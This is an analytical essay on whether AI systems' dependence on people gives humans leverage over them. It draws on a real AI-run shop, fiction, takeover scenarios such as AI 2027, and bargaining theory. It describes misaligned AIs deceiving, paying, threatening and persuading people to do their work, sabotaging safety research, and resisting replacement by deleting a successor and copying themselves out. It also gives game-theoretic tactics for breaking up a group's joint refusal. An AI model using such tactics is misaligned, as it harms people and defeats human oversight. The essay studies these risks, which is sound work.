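# How Far AI Systems Depend on People, and Whether That Gives People Leverage Over Them

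## What it means for an AI to need people

An AI system named Luna manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells candles, books and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to run a retail business. Luna orders the stock and sets the prices, but it cannot put anything on a shelf, so it hired two people. In its blog post, *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists a body first among the things it lacks.

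Every AI system in use today depends on many people. The programs run on chips in data centres, the data centres need power stations, and people build, staff and repair all of it. Some find this reassuring because they think an AI that needs people will have to stay on good terms with them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds versions of this hope among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars, and argues against it. Whether the hope is justified depends largely on what "need" means, which people the AI needs, and what the AI's dependence lets those people do.

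### Agents, goals and takeover

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, spending money or running software. Luna, which found contractors, interviewed applicants by phone and bought the stock, is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops hardly counts as one.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This differs from a mistake, such as ordering the wrong candles, which an agent's owners can correct. A misaligned agent orders whatever serves its own goal, and its owners' corrections interfere with that goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the worry as an AI pursuing goals that no human desires, and rejects the common idea that only a conscious machine could pose such a threat. Mohseni likewise treats an AI's preferences as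 a summary of what it reliably does, without reference to its inner states.

The usual argument for why such a system would seek power is that more resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI may pursue both whatever its ultimate goal is (Thompson, 2025, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

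A takeover happens when an AI, or several AIs acting together, gain control over society that people cannot reverse. Human extinction is one form of it, but everyone might also still be alive, fed and at work afterwards. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also counts the loss of humanity's control over its own future, and a general disenfranchisement that leaves people unable to lead flourishing lives. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related outcome, permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while living in material comfort.

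An AI depends on people if it would stop running or fall short of its goals without something they do. These two failures can easily happen separately. If the staff of Andon Market walked out, the shop would fail but Luna would keep running. Luna itself would stop if the electricity grid's engineers walked out for long enough.

Leverage is the ability to change what an AI does by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs. Mohseni uses the word more broadly, to include any power to make an AI worse off if bargaining fails. The narrower sense fits the question of dependence better, because people can sabotage an AI that does not need them.

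### Operators, supply-chain workers and hired helpers

Operators are the people and companies that run an AI system and can change it or switch it off. Luna's operators are Andon Labs and, less directly, Anthropic, which makes the underlying model. Operators can withhold computing power, money, passwords and permissions, with almost immediate effect. They can also alter the AI, while everyone else can only withhold things it needs. Operators have this control only if the AI runs on their machines, so they would have no control over a copy that had escaped to computers elsewhere.

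Supply-chain workers make and maintain the chips, buildings, power and networks on which AI runs. How soon AI would be affected if they stopped work varies enormously by job. Without grid engineers, a data centre might lose power at the first serious fault, though backup generators would keep it running for a while. Without chipmakers, existing machines would keep running for years. According to a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, a GPU, the kind of chip on which most advanced AI runs, lasts about five to seven years. An AI trying to multiply would run short of chips much sooner, since more copies eventually need more chips.

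An AI agent may also depend on hired helpers, people it recruits itself through pay, persuasion, deception or threats. If they withhold a task, such as carrying a box, opening a door or signing a form, the agent immediately loses that task but usually nothing else. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reported that errors in the staff rota closed Andon Market for several days. A closure like that stops the business but does not affect the chips on which the agent runs.

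In practice, an AI's need for people can be hard to separate from a company's. The AI Luna picked its two shop workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). If they refused to work, they would be refusing Andon Labs as much as Luna.

### Five conditions for leverage

A person can do work that an AI needs and still have no leverage over it. Leverage requires five conditions to be true at once, and there are everyday examples of each one failing.

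1. The AI needs the work. A lift attendant who refuses to press the buttons changes nothing if the passengers can press them.
2. The AI cannot get the work elsewhere. Bus drivers go on strike and the company has replacements at the wheel by Monday. The buses need drivers as much as they ever did, just not those drivers. Mohseni derives a version of this in a formal model: if an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would get if no deal were made (its outside option), however badly the AI needs the input.
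3. The people doing the work know whom it serves. The only manufacturer of a certain valve sells through a wholesaler, and never learns that most of her valves go to a plant she has campaigned to close. She could shut it down and has no idea. An AI agent can create the same ignorance by keeping quiet. Luna did not always tell applicants in phone interviews that it was an AI, Observer reported.
4. Enough of them can refuse together. Every tenant in a block would withhold the rent if the others did, but they have no way of finding out who is willing, and the landlord evicts the first one to try. What they lack is a joint refusal, in which enough people withhold the same work at the same time for the work to stop.
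5. They can do so in time, and at a cost they will bear. Fruit pickers who walk out the week after the harvest have missed their chance. Nurses could bring a hospital to a halt within the hour, and most never would, because the patients would pay for it.

The cost in the fifth condition grows as people come to rely on an AI. A hospital that has handed its scheduling, records and drug orders to an AI system can still switch it off, but doing so would disrupt all three. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

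The groups seem to have different kinds of leverage. Operators know which AI they serve and can act within minutes, but there are few of them, and a company may depend on income from the system it would have to shut down. Chip engineers are hard to replace. According to the AI Impacts post, they keep much of their knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. But a chip engineer's refusal to work might take years to have an effect, and a worker at a quartz mine or a transformer factory may not know that any of the output goes to AI. Hired helpers seem to have the least leverage, because an agent that found one courier online can usually find another.

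### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who say that "AI needs us" may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI that needs people would be harmed if it killed or lost them all. The strong claim is that people can therefore direct or stop such an AI.

The AI Impacts post argues for the weak claim. It considers what would happen to the AI after a scenario described by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. With today's infrastructure, the AI would lose its electricity, then have nobody to make spare parts, and eventually run out of working chips, so killing everyone would also destroy the AI.

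A clever enough AI might work out how to do all those jobs itself. The post accepts this, but argues that an AI that had never run a grid or a chip factory would be relying on untested skills for its future, and that people would find it much easier to spot an AI practising chip manufacture than one concealing its goals. The AI might instead enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of specialists scattered across the world. It might also not care whether it survived. The argument would then fail, but there would also be much less reason to expect the AI to seek power, since the argument and that expectation both depend on the AI having long-term goals.

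One reader objected in the comments that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial workarounds. The objection is fair as it applies to how long an AI would need people, but the weak claim still holds during that time. The same reader considered it obvious that the period would be longer than zero days.

However, the weak claim implies less protection for people than it seems to. An AI that needed ten million technicians, farmers and doctors would have no reason, on this argument alone, to spare anybody else. The protection also ends once AI is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems, with their machines and infrastructure, could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. A misaligned AI could also harm people before then if it misjudged when it would become self-sufficient and acted too soon.

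Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

She is right that the strong claim does not follow from the weak one. The weak claim compares today's world with one in which everyone is gone. The strong claim compares everyone working as usual with some particular people stopping while the rest carry on. A city would starve without farmers, but farmers do not govern cities. Establishing the strong claim requires showing that some actual group meets all five conditions, and dependence establishes only the first.

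In 1863, Samuel Butler imagined people being subject to machines that depended on them. In "Darwin among the Machines", reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, he supposed that machines would treat people kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". He compared people to horses, dogs, cattle and sheep. People need their livestock and look after it, but the livestock has no say in how the farm is run.

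Thompson considers a superintelligence, an AI with abilities far beyond those of the best humans, that wants what people produce and has no rival they could flee to. If it is patient enough, it does best by taking part of their output and leaving them able to produce more, which makes it "a rational autocrat rather than a ravager". Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. When the AI systems cannot recover from breakdowns without human help, a fall in the human population causes the AI population to fall too. This reduces the harm to humans, so their numbers never reach zero, even when the AI systems do too little good for human numbers to grow. Both results depend on the models' assumptions, but they show that the weak claim can be true while the strong one is false.

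Thompson also describes how people could get more than survival. They could threaten to produce only what they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance for anything more. That would give them real leverage, but an enormous number of people would have to refuse together.

The strong claim covers both stopping an AI and directing it. People can stop an AI by withholding enough of what it needs for long enough. To direct it, they must also set terms and be able to tell whether the AI is keeping them, which is hard when the AI can outthink its inspectors.

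### What different kinds of evidence can show

Stories and scenarios can show how an AI might recruit people and where its plan would depend on their consent, but a vivid plot does not make an outcome likely. Bargaining theory works out what follows if the parties have certain aims and alternatives, without establishing whether any real AI fits those assumptions. History offers examples of rulers who needed their subjects' work, though those rulers were human and could not copy themselves or go without sleep. Data on workforces and infrastructure show how many people AI needs now and for what, which bears on the first two conditions, but they cannot show whether anyone would refuse. Forecasts address how long the need will last, and they are judgements about machines that do not exist yet.

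The remaining evidence concerns behaviour. Experiments can measure how readily people obey or help an AI system, but usually with little at stake and a researcher in charge. Some AI agents already hire and pay real workers, but companies like Andon Labs are responsible for these agents and can step in. The closest evidence to people refusing to cooperate with an AI that needs them comes from cases in which workers or operators at AI companies have withheld cooperation, because these show who was willing to refuse and what consequences they faced. Even so, workers who protest against managers are not refusing to cooperate with an AI, and a company that pauses its own model still controls it.

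## Stories and scenarios in which an AI recruits people

For at least sixty years, novelists have imagined how a machine might get people to do its work. In the past decade, AI researchers and economists have written their own scenarios, some as short stories and others as forecasts with dates and footnotes. A scenario writer has to settle practical details that a general argument can skip, such as who signs the lease and who carries the box, so a finished scenario can show that a course of events is coherent. Added detail also makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true, because more things have to happen.

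*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, starting in 2025, in which a company can lose control of its AI. It was written by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", and it compares guessing the strategy of an AI that outclasses the best humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Novels have a different bias, because novelists need to give their human characters something to do. They therefore have a good reason to invent an AI that depends on human help, such as one that needs a burglar.

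The AIs in these plots get people to work for them in four ways. They offer people something they want in return, deceive them about whom the work serves or what it will do, or threaten them so that refusing is worse than obeying. They also persuade people that the work is worth doing or that the AI deserves their trust. Most of the plots combine several of these methods.

### Paying people and hiding the purpose

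In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a dying game designer leaves behind a program that starts up when his obituary appears. It secretly takes over hundreds of companies and spends their money recruiting followers because, like any AI without a body, it needs people for jobs that software cannot do. The program carries out its maker's plan, so it is not misaligned in the usual sense.

The program offers each recruit something that person lacks. It gets a convicted killer out of prison, gives him a new identity, and finds his missing son a safe home. It gives a television reporter who has just lost her job a new career spreading its propaganda. The recruits accept even though they know they will be working for a program.

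Pay mainly defeats the second condition for leverage, that the AI cannot get the work elsewhere, because the AI can hire someone else if one recruit refuses. Private offers also weaken the fourth condition, since they give each person who might join a refusal a separate reason to break it. But paid helpers can still quit, and an AI that relies on pay alone has to keep offering them enough to prefer the work to anything else they might want.

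In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute uses both payment and a threat to secure a hacker's help. Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI, which is illegal and which it cannot do alone. It needs people to enter a family's villa on a space station and get a password from the only family member who is awake. It assembles a crew through Armitage, a front man whose personality it built over the mind of a broken soldier. Armitage hires the hacker, Case, who cannot work because a former employer damaged his nerves. The fee includes a cure, but Armitage also has a slow poison put in Case's body and will neutralize it only when the job is done.

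Case and Molly, the crew's hired fighter, grow suspicious of their boss, investigate him and trace him to the AI. They now meet the third condition, knowing whom they serve, but this helps them very little, because refusing would still leave Case crippled. One recruit changes sides, and Molly ends up a prisoner. Armitage reverts to his old self, and Wintermute kills him. The plan survives only because the woman with the password eventually sides with the crew and says it under some pressure. She probably has more leverage than anyone else in the book, since nobody else in the villa can supply the word.

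Deception can work on a much larger scale when the helpers never meet the machine. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, imagines this in an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which appeared as Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret team inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and uses it to take over the world. The Omegas do the recruiting themselves, because hiring staff and buying advertisements are among the things they do not trust Prometheus to do. (Andon Labs gave a far weaker system the job of finding staff for its shop.)

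Prometheus makes films, and the Omegas hire screenwriters so that nobody asks who really writes the scripts. They also hire engineers to build large computing centres around the world, owned by shell companies. The people who build and run these centres think they are managing an ordinary commercial cloud service. Scientists at several sites receive research reports written by Prometheus and believe they came from colleagues at the other sites.

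Prometheus needs the engineers' work, and within minutes they could switch off the machines that the whole plan depends on. They have no reason to, because the third condition fails. The fourth condition then fails too, because people who don't know that they share an employer are very unlikely to strike against it.

The Omegas also use money to influence people, including people they don't employ. Their companies put people out of work, then hire many of them for community projects and donate generously to local politicians. In the story, the Omegas can afford this because the poorest half of the world earned about 4% of global income before Prometheus, so a modest share of the profits is enough to win their votes. Powerful people resist but cannot agree on what to demand, and the few rulers who refuse to sell out lose power in coups or uprisings.

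The Omegas remain in charge throughout the excerpt, so it is a story about people misusing an AI that obeys them. It is relevant to a misaligned AI only if the AI could do the Omegas' part itself or deceive them too. The AI would then have to do considerably more than Prometheus does, because the Omegas rent the first servers, set up the companies and keep Prometheus off the internet.

### Threats

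In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the people who serve the machine know what they are serving. The American president gives a computer irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, and the computer soon discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. When the two governments cut the link between the computers, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, and the computers destroy the missiles in flight, though the explosions kill thousands of people.

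Charles Forbin, who built Colossus, then plans with Guardian's creator to have maintenance crews quietly disable the missiles, a few at a time. The missiles need routine maintenance, which only people can do, so the plan is an attempt to turn dependence into leverage. It comes close to meeting the conditions, because the work is essential, the computers cannot get it elsewhere, and the conspirators know exactly whom they serve. Coordination is harder, since Colossus monitors Forbin with cameras and microphones. A colleague pretends to be his lover so that the two of them can pass messages in private.

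The plan fails when Colossus notices the tampering. It detonates the warhead in its silo and sends a missile to Los Angeles. By then Guardian's creator is dead, because the computers have ordered the killing of scientists they think they don't need.

A threat defeats the fifth condition by making the consequences of refusal worse than people will bear. Surveillance helps by undermining the fourth. But to make a credible threat, the AI must already be able to do serious harm, and its victims will know who their enemy is. Colossus can do such harm only because a government gave it an arsenal. The program in Suarez's *Daemon* reaches a similar position by infecting companies. American officials, afraid of what it would do to those companies if the government told the truth, convict an innocent detective of staging the whole affair as a hoax.

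### Persuading the people who hold the switch

In *AI 2027*, the AI needs people's permission more than their labor. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, an AI researcher that wants to keep learning, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-4 plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Whether it gets the chance depends on OpenBrain's managers and government officials, who share an oversight committee.

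An older AI system finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. The safety team asks to suspend Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Despite these warnings, the committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

The committee has nearly everything that leverage requires. Agent-4 runs on OpenBrain's computers and cannot get its permissions elsewhere, and the committee's ten members meet in one room, so they can easily refuse together. But they have no proof against Agent-4, only circumstantial evidence. They also have a lot to lose by refusing, since a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The third condition fails in an unusual way, because the members know which AI they are dealing with but most of them are wrong about whose goals it serves.

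Agent-5's lobbying begins only after this vote, so competition between people causes much of the damage before the AI has to persuade anybody. Agent-5 then keeps alarming evidence from the committee and makes sure it sees reassuring evidence. It gives senior officials excellent advice, trades favours between politicians and becomes so useful that losing it would feel like losing a close friend, which makes refusing it a little harder each week.

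According to *AI 2027*, the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the plot more believable, because the committee already wants to hear that it can carry on, but it also makes the result depend heavily on what these particular people want. A committee with no competitor to worry about might have voted the other way.

Being able to shut Agent-5 down gives people some leverage over it for a while. By December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it mostly follows the rules and waits. But this good behaviour also persuades people to give it more control.

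The first condition, that the AI needs the work people do, holds under all four means until machines can do that work. In the branch of *AI 2027* that follows the committee's vote, the United States uses its AI to industrialise quickly and manufacture robots, which it wanted to do anyway. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra cites the scenario as an example of how an AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret.

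### Stories in which people refuse

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) summarises the second ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and, unlike in the first ending, shuts it down. The operators don't need help from chipmakers or electricians, because they know Agent-4 is misaligned and they control the computers it runs on.

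The two endings are not equally good evidence. *AI 2027* presents the first as the outcome that seemed most plausible. The second starts from a chosen outcome, in which people stay in control, and follows the most likely path to it. It therefore shows only that a coherent path to a successful refusal can be constructed.

A smaller refusal succeeds in the same scenario. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after intense protests from employees, who evidently have leverage over the government.

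In *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025), a short story narrated by the AI of the title, people come close to winning by force. Agent 002 learns that its makers are training a replacement, so it wipes out the new model and copies itself to servers around the world. It tries and fails to take control of governments and power grids without most people noticing. People bomb its data centres, cut undersea cables and attack its robots, for which it has no good spare parts. It can seize the electricity grid fairly easily but struggles to keep it running under constant attack.

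They manage this even though the fourth condition is only partly met. About a third of humanity opposes Agent 002. Another third refuses to believe that it is acting on its own and blames the first group. The rest hold various views, and some cheer it on. Its makers spend the crucial early period denying that it had anything to do with the attacks, hoping to save their reputation. Agent 002 encourages these quarrels and benefits from them without recruiting anyone.

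When the AI is close to defeat, it releases a virus that leaves about one billion people alive. It can do without the others because the electronics industry has by then automated its key processes, which the narrator calls "pure coincidence". It wonders what it would have done if the grid and telephone networks had needed people every day, and decides it might have released the virus anyway, perhaps earlier.

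This possibility complicates the weak claim that an AI which needs people would be harmed by losing them all. Agent 002 never plans to kill everyone, and it judges that it could still rebuild with fewer people, though that would have been harder. An AI that is losing a war may also care more about surviving the week than about what it will need next year. Growiec does not show that a real AI would reason this way, but the story illustrates that people who withhold what an AI needs may provoke an attack as well as a concession.

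Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Human Resources* (Reactor, 2025) is a much quieter story, in which being needed does not give a person power. An investment firm's machines dismiss every employee except Tim Stock, a trainee who has become head of human resources because nobody else is left. The machines had dismissed the managing director three weeks earlier. A robot secretary explains that the machines need a human to watch them work, because otherwise they would have no point.

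Stock is therefore necessary, but he has never been consulted about anything, and he never tests how much leverage he has. One reader reasonably asked in the comments below the story why he could not do his observing from Cancún or Switzerland. His leverage depends on whether the firm needs him in particular or would accept any human, which Tchaikovsky leaves open. He could demand almost anything in the first case, but in the second the firm could offer his job to one of the twenty people he has just dismissed.

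### What the plots take for granted

The AIs in these stories rarely lack money. In the Nautilus excerpt, Prometheus does small online jobs under false names and earns more than two dollars for every dollar the Omegas spend on cloud computing. The profits soon reach about $1 million a day, so the team doesn't have to ask the company's chief financial officer for money. This is convenient for the plot, because the officer would have asked what the money was for and might have refused. The program in *Daemon* avoids having to ask for money by taking over companies.

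Secrecy matters most where the AI relies on deception. Tegmark's scientists receive reports supposedly written by colleagues at other sites, and they apparently never call those colleagues, though a single conference call could expose the deception. A team of lawyers must also know who owns the companies, and none of them reveals it. In *Neuromancer* and *AI 2027*, people do share what they know and discover at least part of the truth, so something else, such as poison or a foreign competitor, has to stop them from acting on it.

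The successful machines also plan extremely well. Prometheus produces a detailed growth plan for the Omegas in its first week, and the program in *Daemon* anticipates its pursuers even though its creator is dead. Agent 002 is the exception, as it admits to tactical mistakes, regrets never practising in secret, and nearly loses.

The physical steps are the easiest to overlook. Agent 002 designs its virus without being able to test it in a laboratory, then releases it from virology laboratories in 30 places at once. Growiec never explains who or what grew the virus, or how it left the buildings. If the work needed even one technician in each laboratory, the AI would have had to pay, deceive, threaten or persuade 30 people, and any of them could have called the police.

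## When being needed gives bargaining power

A technician whose work an AI needs can obey it, call the police, or bargain with it for more money or a say in what it does. Sociologists and economists have studied such bargains between people, firms and nations for decades, and much of their reasoning applies to any two parties that each want something from the other. It shows why two people who do equally essential work may have very different amounts of influence.

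### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so.

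His example is two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns because they need each other equally. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only the first. The second child is as good a playmate as ever, but the first can now play with somebody else and slowly comes to dominate, even if neither child understands why.

A technician would lose power in the same way if the AI found another technician. Emerson asks whether people value physicists above plumbers because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace, and suggests that scarcity is decisive. If he is right, the people with the most leverage over an AI may be those who are hardest to replace rather than those who do its most important work.

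Emerson lists four ways to reduce an imbalance of power. The weaker side can learn to want less of what the stronger side provides, find other sources of it, make the stronger side want more from it in return, or deny the stronger side its alternatives. The last of these usually takes a coalition, such as a trade union. An AI on the weaker side could use the same methods, for example by having robots built to replace its technicians or by making itself so useful that people would hate to lose it.

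The weaker side may also adjust its values until the stronger side's demands no longer hurt. Emerson calls this "cost reduction" and points out that it can leave the relationship as unequal as before. If people came to enjoy taking instructions from an AI, they would have no more power over it than when they resented doing so.

The theory assumes that each side can grant or deny what the other wants. The livestock in Samuel Butler's comparison cannot, so being needed gives them no power.

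### Dividing the gains from a deal

Emerson's theory predicts who will have more power but not how much. To work out how much, economists usually start from a theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this theory and its successors. Nash assumed two rational parties with equal bargaining skill. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains, where a party's gain is what it gets beyond its outside option, which is what it would have with no deal. If both parties care only about money and neither minds risk, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus. The surplus is what the deal adds to the two outside options combined.

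Suppose a project earns an AI agent $100 a day with a technician and nothing without one, and the technician could earn $20 a day elsewhere. Together they make $80 a day more than they would apart. Each gets half of that, so the technician receives $20 + $40 = $60 and the AI keeps $40. The product of their gains is then 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 30 × 50 = 1,500 if she received $50. Her pay can stand for any concession the AI can put a price on, such as letting people inspect its work.

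Now suppose a second technician can do the job equally well and could also earn $20 elsewhere. If the AI can make the two bid against each other, each will accept anything over $20 rather than lose the job, so the pay falls towards $20. The same happens to whole groups of people in Mohseni's model.

Even a poor replacement can reduce a worker's bargaining power. An exercise in Miklánek's *Game Theory* describes a worker who could earn a firm €30 an hour and has an offer of €10 elsewhere. Another worker would accept €5 but would earn the firm only €15. Hiring the second worker would leave the firm with €10, so Nash's split gives the first worker €15 an hour, instead of the €20 she would get if there were no replacement.

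The technician's pay also depends on how the AI negotiates. Binmore and his co-authors describe a seller with one item and two buyers, one of whom values it slightly more than the other. If the seller can take bids from both at once, competition gives the seller nearly all of the gain. If the seller has to telephone one buyer at a time, the price is the same as if the lower-valuing buyer did not exist, because hanging up on the higher-valuing buyer only starts a negotiation with someone who has less to offer. By the same reasoning, if the AI negotiates with one person at a time, a slightly less able rival might not reduce the first technician's pay at all. But an AI agent can probably hold many conversations at once, which makes an auction more likely, especially if many people apply for each job.

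Finally, suppose there is only one technician, but a robot could do her work for $50 a day. The AI could then make $50 without her, so the surplus shrinks to 100 − 50 − 20 = $30 and she gets $20 + $15 = $35. That is $25 a day less than she would get if the robot didn't exist, even though the AI never uses it. In general, her pay is half the value of the project plus half the difference between her outside option and the AI's, which here is 50 + (20 − 50)/2 = $35.

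### Whether an unused alternative counts

Some economists would dispute these figures. According to the outside option principle, an alternative affects the deal only if it is better than what a party would get by staying. Binmore and colleagues derive this from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and delay hurts both. If they are equally patient and earn nothing while they bargain, they split the $100 equally. The technician gets $50 rather than $60, because nobody would believe a threat to give up $50 for a job that pays $20.

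The $50 robot makes no difference either, because using it would leave the AI with $50, the same as the deal does. The AI has a reason to walk away only if the robot costs less than $50, and the technician then has to match the robot's price.

| What the AI can use instead | Her pay under Nash's split | Her pay under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | $50 |
| A robot costing $50 a day | $35 | $50 |
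| A robot costing $40 a day | $30 | $40 |
| A robot costing $30 a day | $25 | $30 |

The numbers differ because the first column is calculated as if the two sides have the other job and the robot for as long as they disagree, and the second as if a side gets its alternative only by leaving for good.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that Nash's solution can describe both kinds of dispute if the starting point for measuring gains fits the parties' reason for settling. If they want to avoid delay, the starting point is what each receives during the delay, such as what the workers and the employer live on during a strike. If they fear that an outside event will end the talks, it is what each would have afterwards.

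So the right answer is $60 if the technician can do casual work for $20 a day while the talks continue, and $35 if the AI can also rent the robot by the day. If taking the other job or buying the robot would end the talks, $50 is a better prediction. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle in *An outside option experiment* and found that it predicted well compared with the conventional method of measuring gains from the outside options.

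However, the principle can fail if the bargaining rules change slightly. It assumes that nobody leaves without hearing one more offer from the other side, as in face-to-face bargaining. If a party can make a final offer by telephone and then hang up, the theory allows outcomes in which the threat to leave works and others in which it does not. An AI that negotiates by message may be closer to the telephone case.

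If the principle holds, a mediocre robot would not weaken people's bargaining position at all. But once the robot was good enough for the AI to prefer it, each further dollar off its price would cut people's pay by a dollar.

Bargaining power also depends on patience. In the model of alternating offers, a technician who minds delay three times as much as the AI does would get a quarter of the $100. An AI might be patient because it has no rent to pay, but one that expects its developers to replace it next month may be less patient than the technician.

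### A hundred people who could refuse

When many people can do the same work, refusal is a problem for the AI only if too many of them refuse. Suppose 100 people are qualified, the AI needs ten, and each person independently refuses with a probability of 80%. On average, 20 people will be willing, twice as many as the AI needs.

If each of the 100 people has a 20% chance of being willing, the number of willing people follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that fewer than ten are willing is about 0.2%. The AI would therefore almost always find the ten people it needs, even with four-fifths of the profession against it. Even if 90% refused, it would fail to find ten only about 45% of the time.

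A small minority can have much more effect when the AI needs nearly everyone. Suppose it needs 90 of the 100 people, and each has only a 20% chance of refusing. On average, 80 will agree, which is ten too few. The probability that at least 90 agree is about 0.6%.

These results depend heavily on people deciding independently, but people read the same news, talk to each other and may belong to the same union. Suppose 95% refuse after bad news about the AI and 65% after good news, and each kind of news is equally likely. The average refusal rate is still 80%, but the AI that needs ten people falls short about 49% of the time instead of 0.2%.

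Correlation between people's refusals helps the AI when it needs 90 people. If 35% refuse after bad news and 5% after good news, it finds enough people about 49% of the time, instead of 0.6% when people decide independently. So people who oppose an AI need to act together when it can manage with a few people, but an AI that needs almost everyone benefits from anything that changes many minds at once, such as a general pay rise or a convincing story.

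### Breaking up a joint refusal

An AI facing a group that might refuse together could try to pay some members not to join in. Economists have studied a similar tactic, called "naked exclusion", in which an existing seller keeps out a new firm that needs a minimum number of customers to survive. The seller persuades just enough buyers to sign contracts that stop them buying from the new firm. The firm stays out, and all the buyers are left with a monopoly, including those who didn't sign.

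The tactic can cost very little. Suppose a project is worth $25 to the AI and needs any two of three technicians, but all three would lose $10 each if it went ahead. Compensating them all would cost $30, more than the project is worth to the AI. So the AI approaches them one at a time, and each can see what the others have done.

If the first technician refuses, the AI can still profit by paying the other two slightly more than $10 each. She cannot stop the project by herself, so she might as well accept a cent. The AI now needs only one more person. The second technician knows that if he refuses, it will pay the third slightly more than $10, so he accepts a cent too. The project goes ahead, and the AI has paid two cents in total.

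The AI can do this only because no technician can stop the project alone. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) emphasise in *Naked Exclusion* that exclusion normally costs a firm too much and is profitable only under limited conditions, such as when firms in the industry cannot survive below a certain size. The technicians could defeat the tactic by binding themselves to accept or refuse as a group. The AI would then have to pay $30 for something worth $25, so it would give up.

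Talking without a binding agreement may not be enough. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment on contracts of this kind. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk beforehand made exclusion less successful and the offers more generous. When the seller could offer different terms to different buyers, letting them talk made exclusion more common and led sellers to make more divide-and-conquer offers.

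Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers reduced the seller's power. This is a little surprising, because secret offers seem a natural way to break up a group. Secrecy probably weakened the seller because people accept a tiny payment only when they can see that refusing is hopeless. People asked to help a dangerous AI would have more at stake than buyers in a laboratory, and some might refuse on principle whatever the others did.

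An AI can avoid much of the bargaining by splitting a task so that nobody sees what the task is for. A locksmith who thinks he is fitting an ordinary lock will charge an ordinary fee, even if the AI would pay a thousand times as much.

But splitting a task also creates more ways for it to fail. If ten people must each do one part and each has a 20% chance of refusing, all ten agree only about 11% of the time, so the AI needs spare candidates. With three people available for each part, it could fill all ten parts about 92% of the time.

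Threats are another substitute for pay, and they work by making the other side's outside option worse. Nash extended his theory to cover them by letting each side first commit to what it will do if the talks fail. Suppose the AI threatens to do $60 of damage to the technician, who could earn $20 elsewhere, and carrying out the threat would cost the AI $10. Without a deal, she would have a net loss of $40 and the AI would lose $10. Her pay is then 50 + (−40 + 10)/2 = $35, compared with $60 without the threat.

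A threat helps the side making it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more, so people can use threats too. If the technician could do $60 of damage to the AI at no cost to herself, her pay would rise to $90.

These figures assume that both sides are certain to carry out their threats. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can make such a commitment. An AI that needs the technician tomorrow has a good reason not to injure her today, but it could still threaten her savings or her reputation.

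### When people need the AI too

As people come to rely on an AI, they also lose more by refusing to work for it. Emerson calls a relationship balanced when two parties depend on each other equally, but he does not think their power cancels out. If they depend on each other heavily, each may have profound control over the other.

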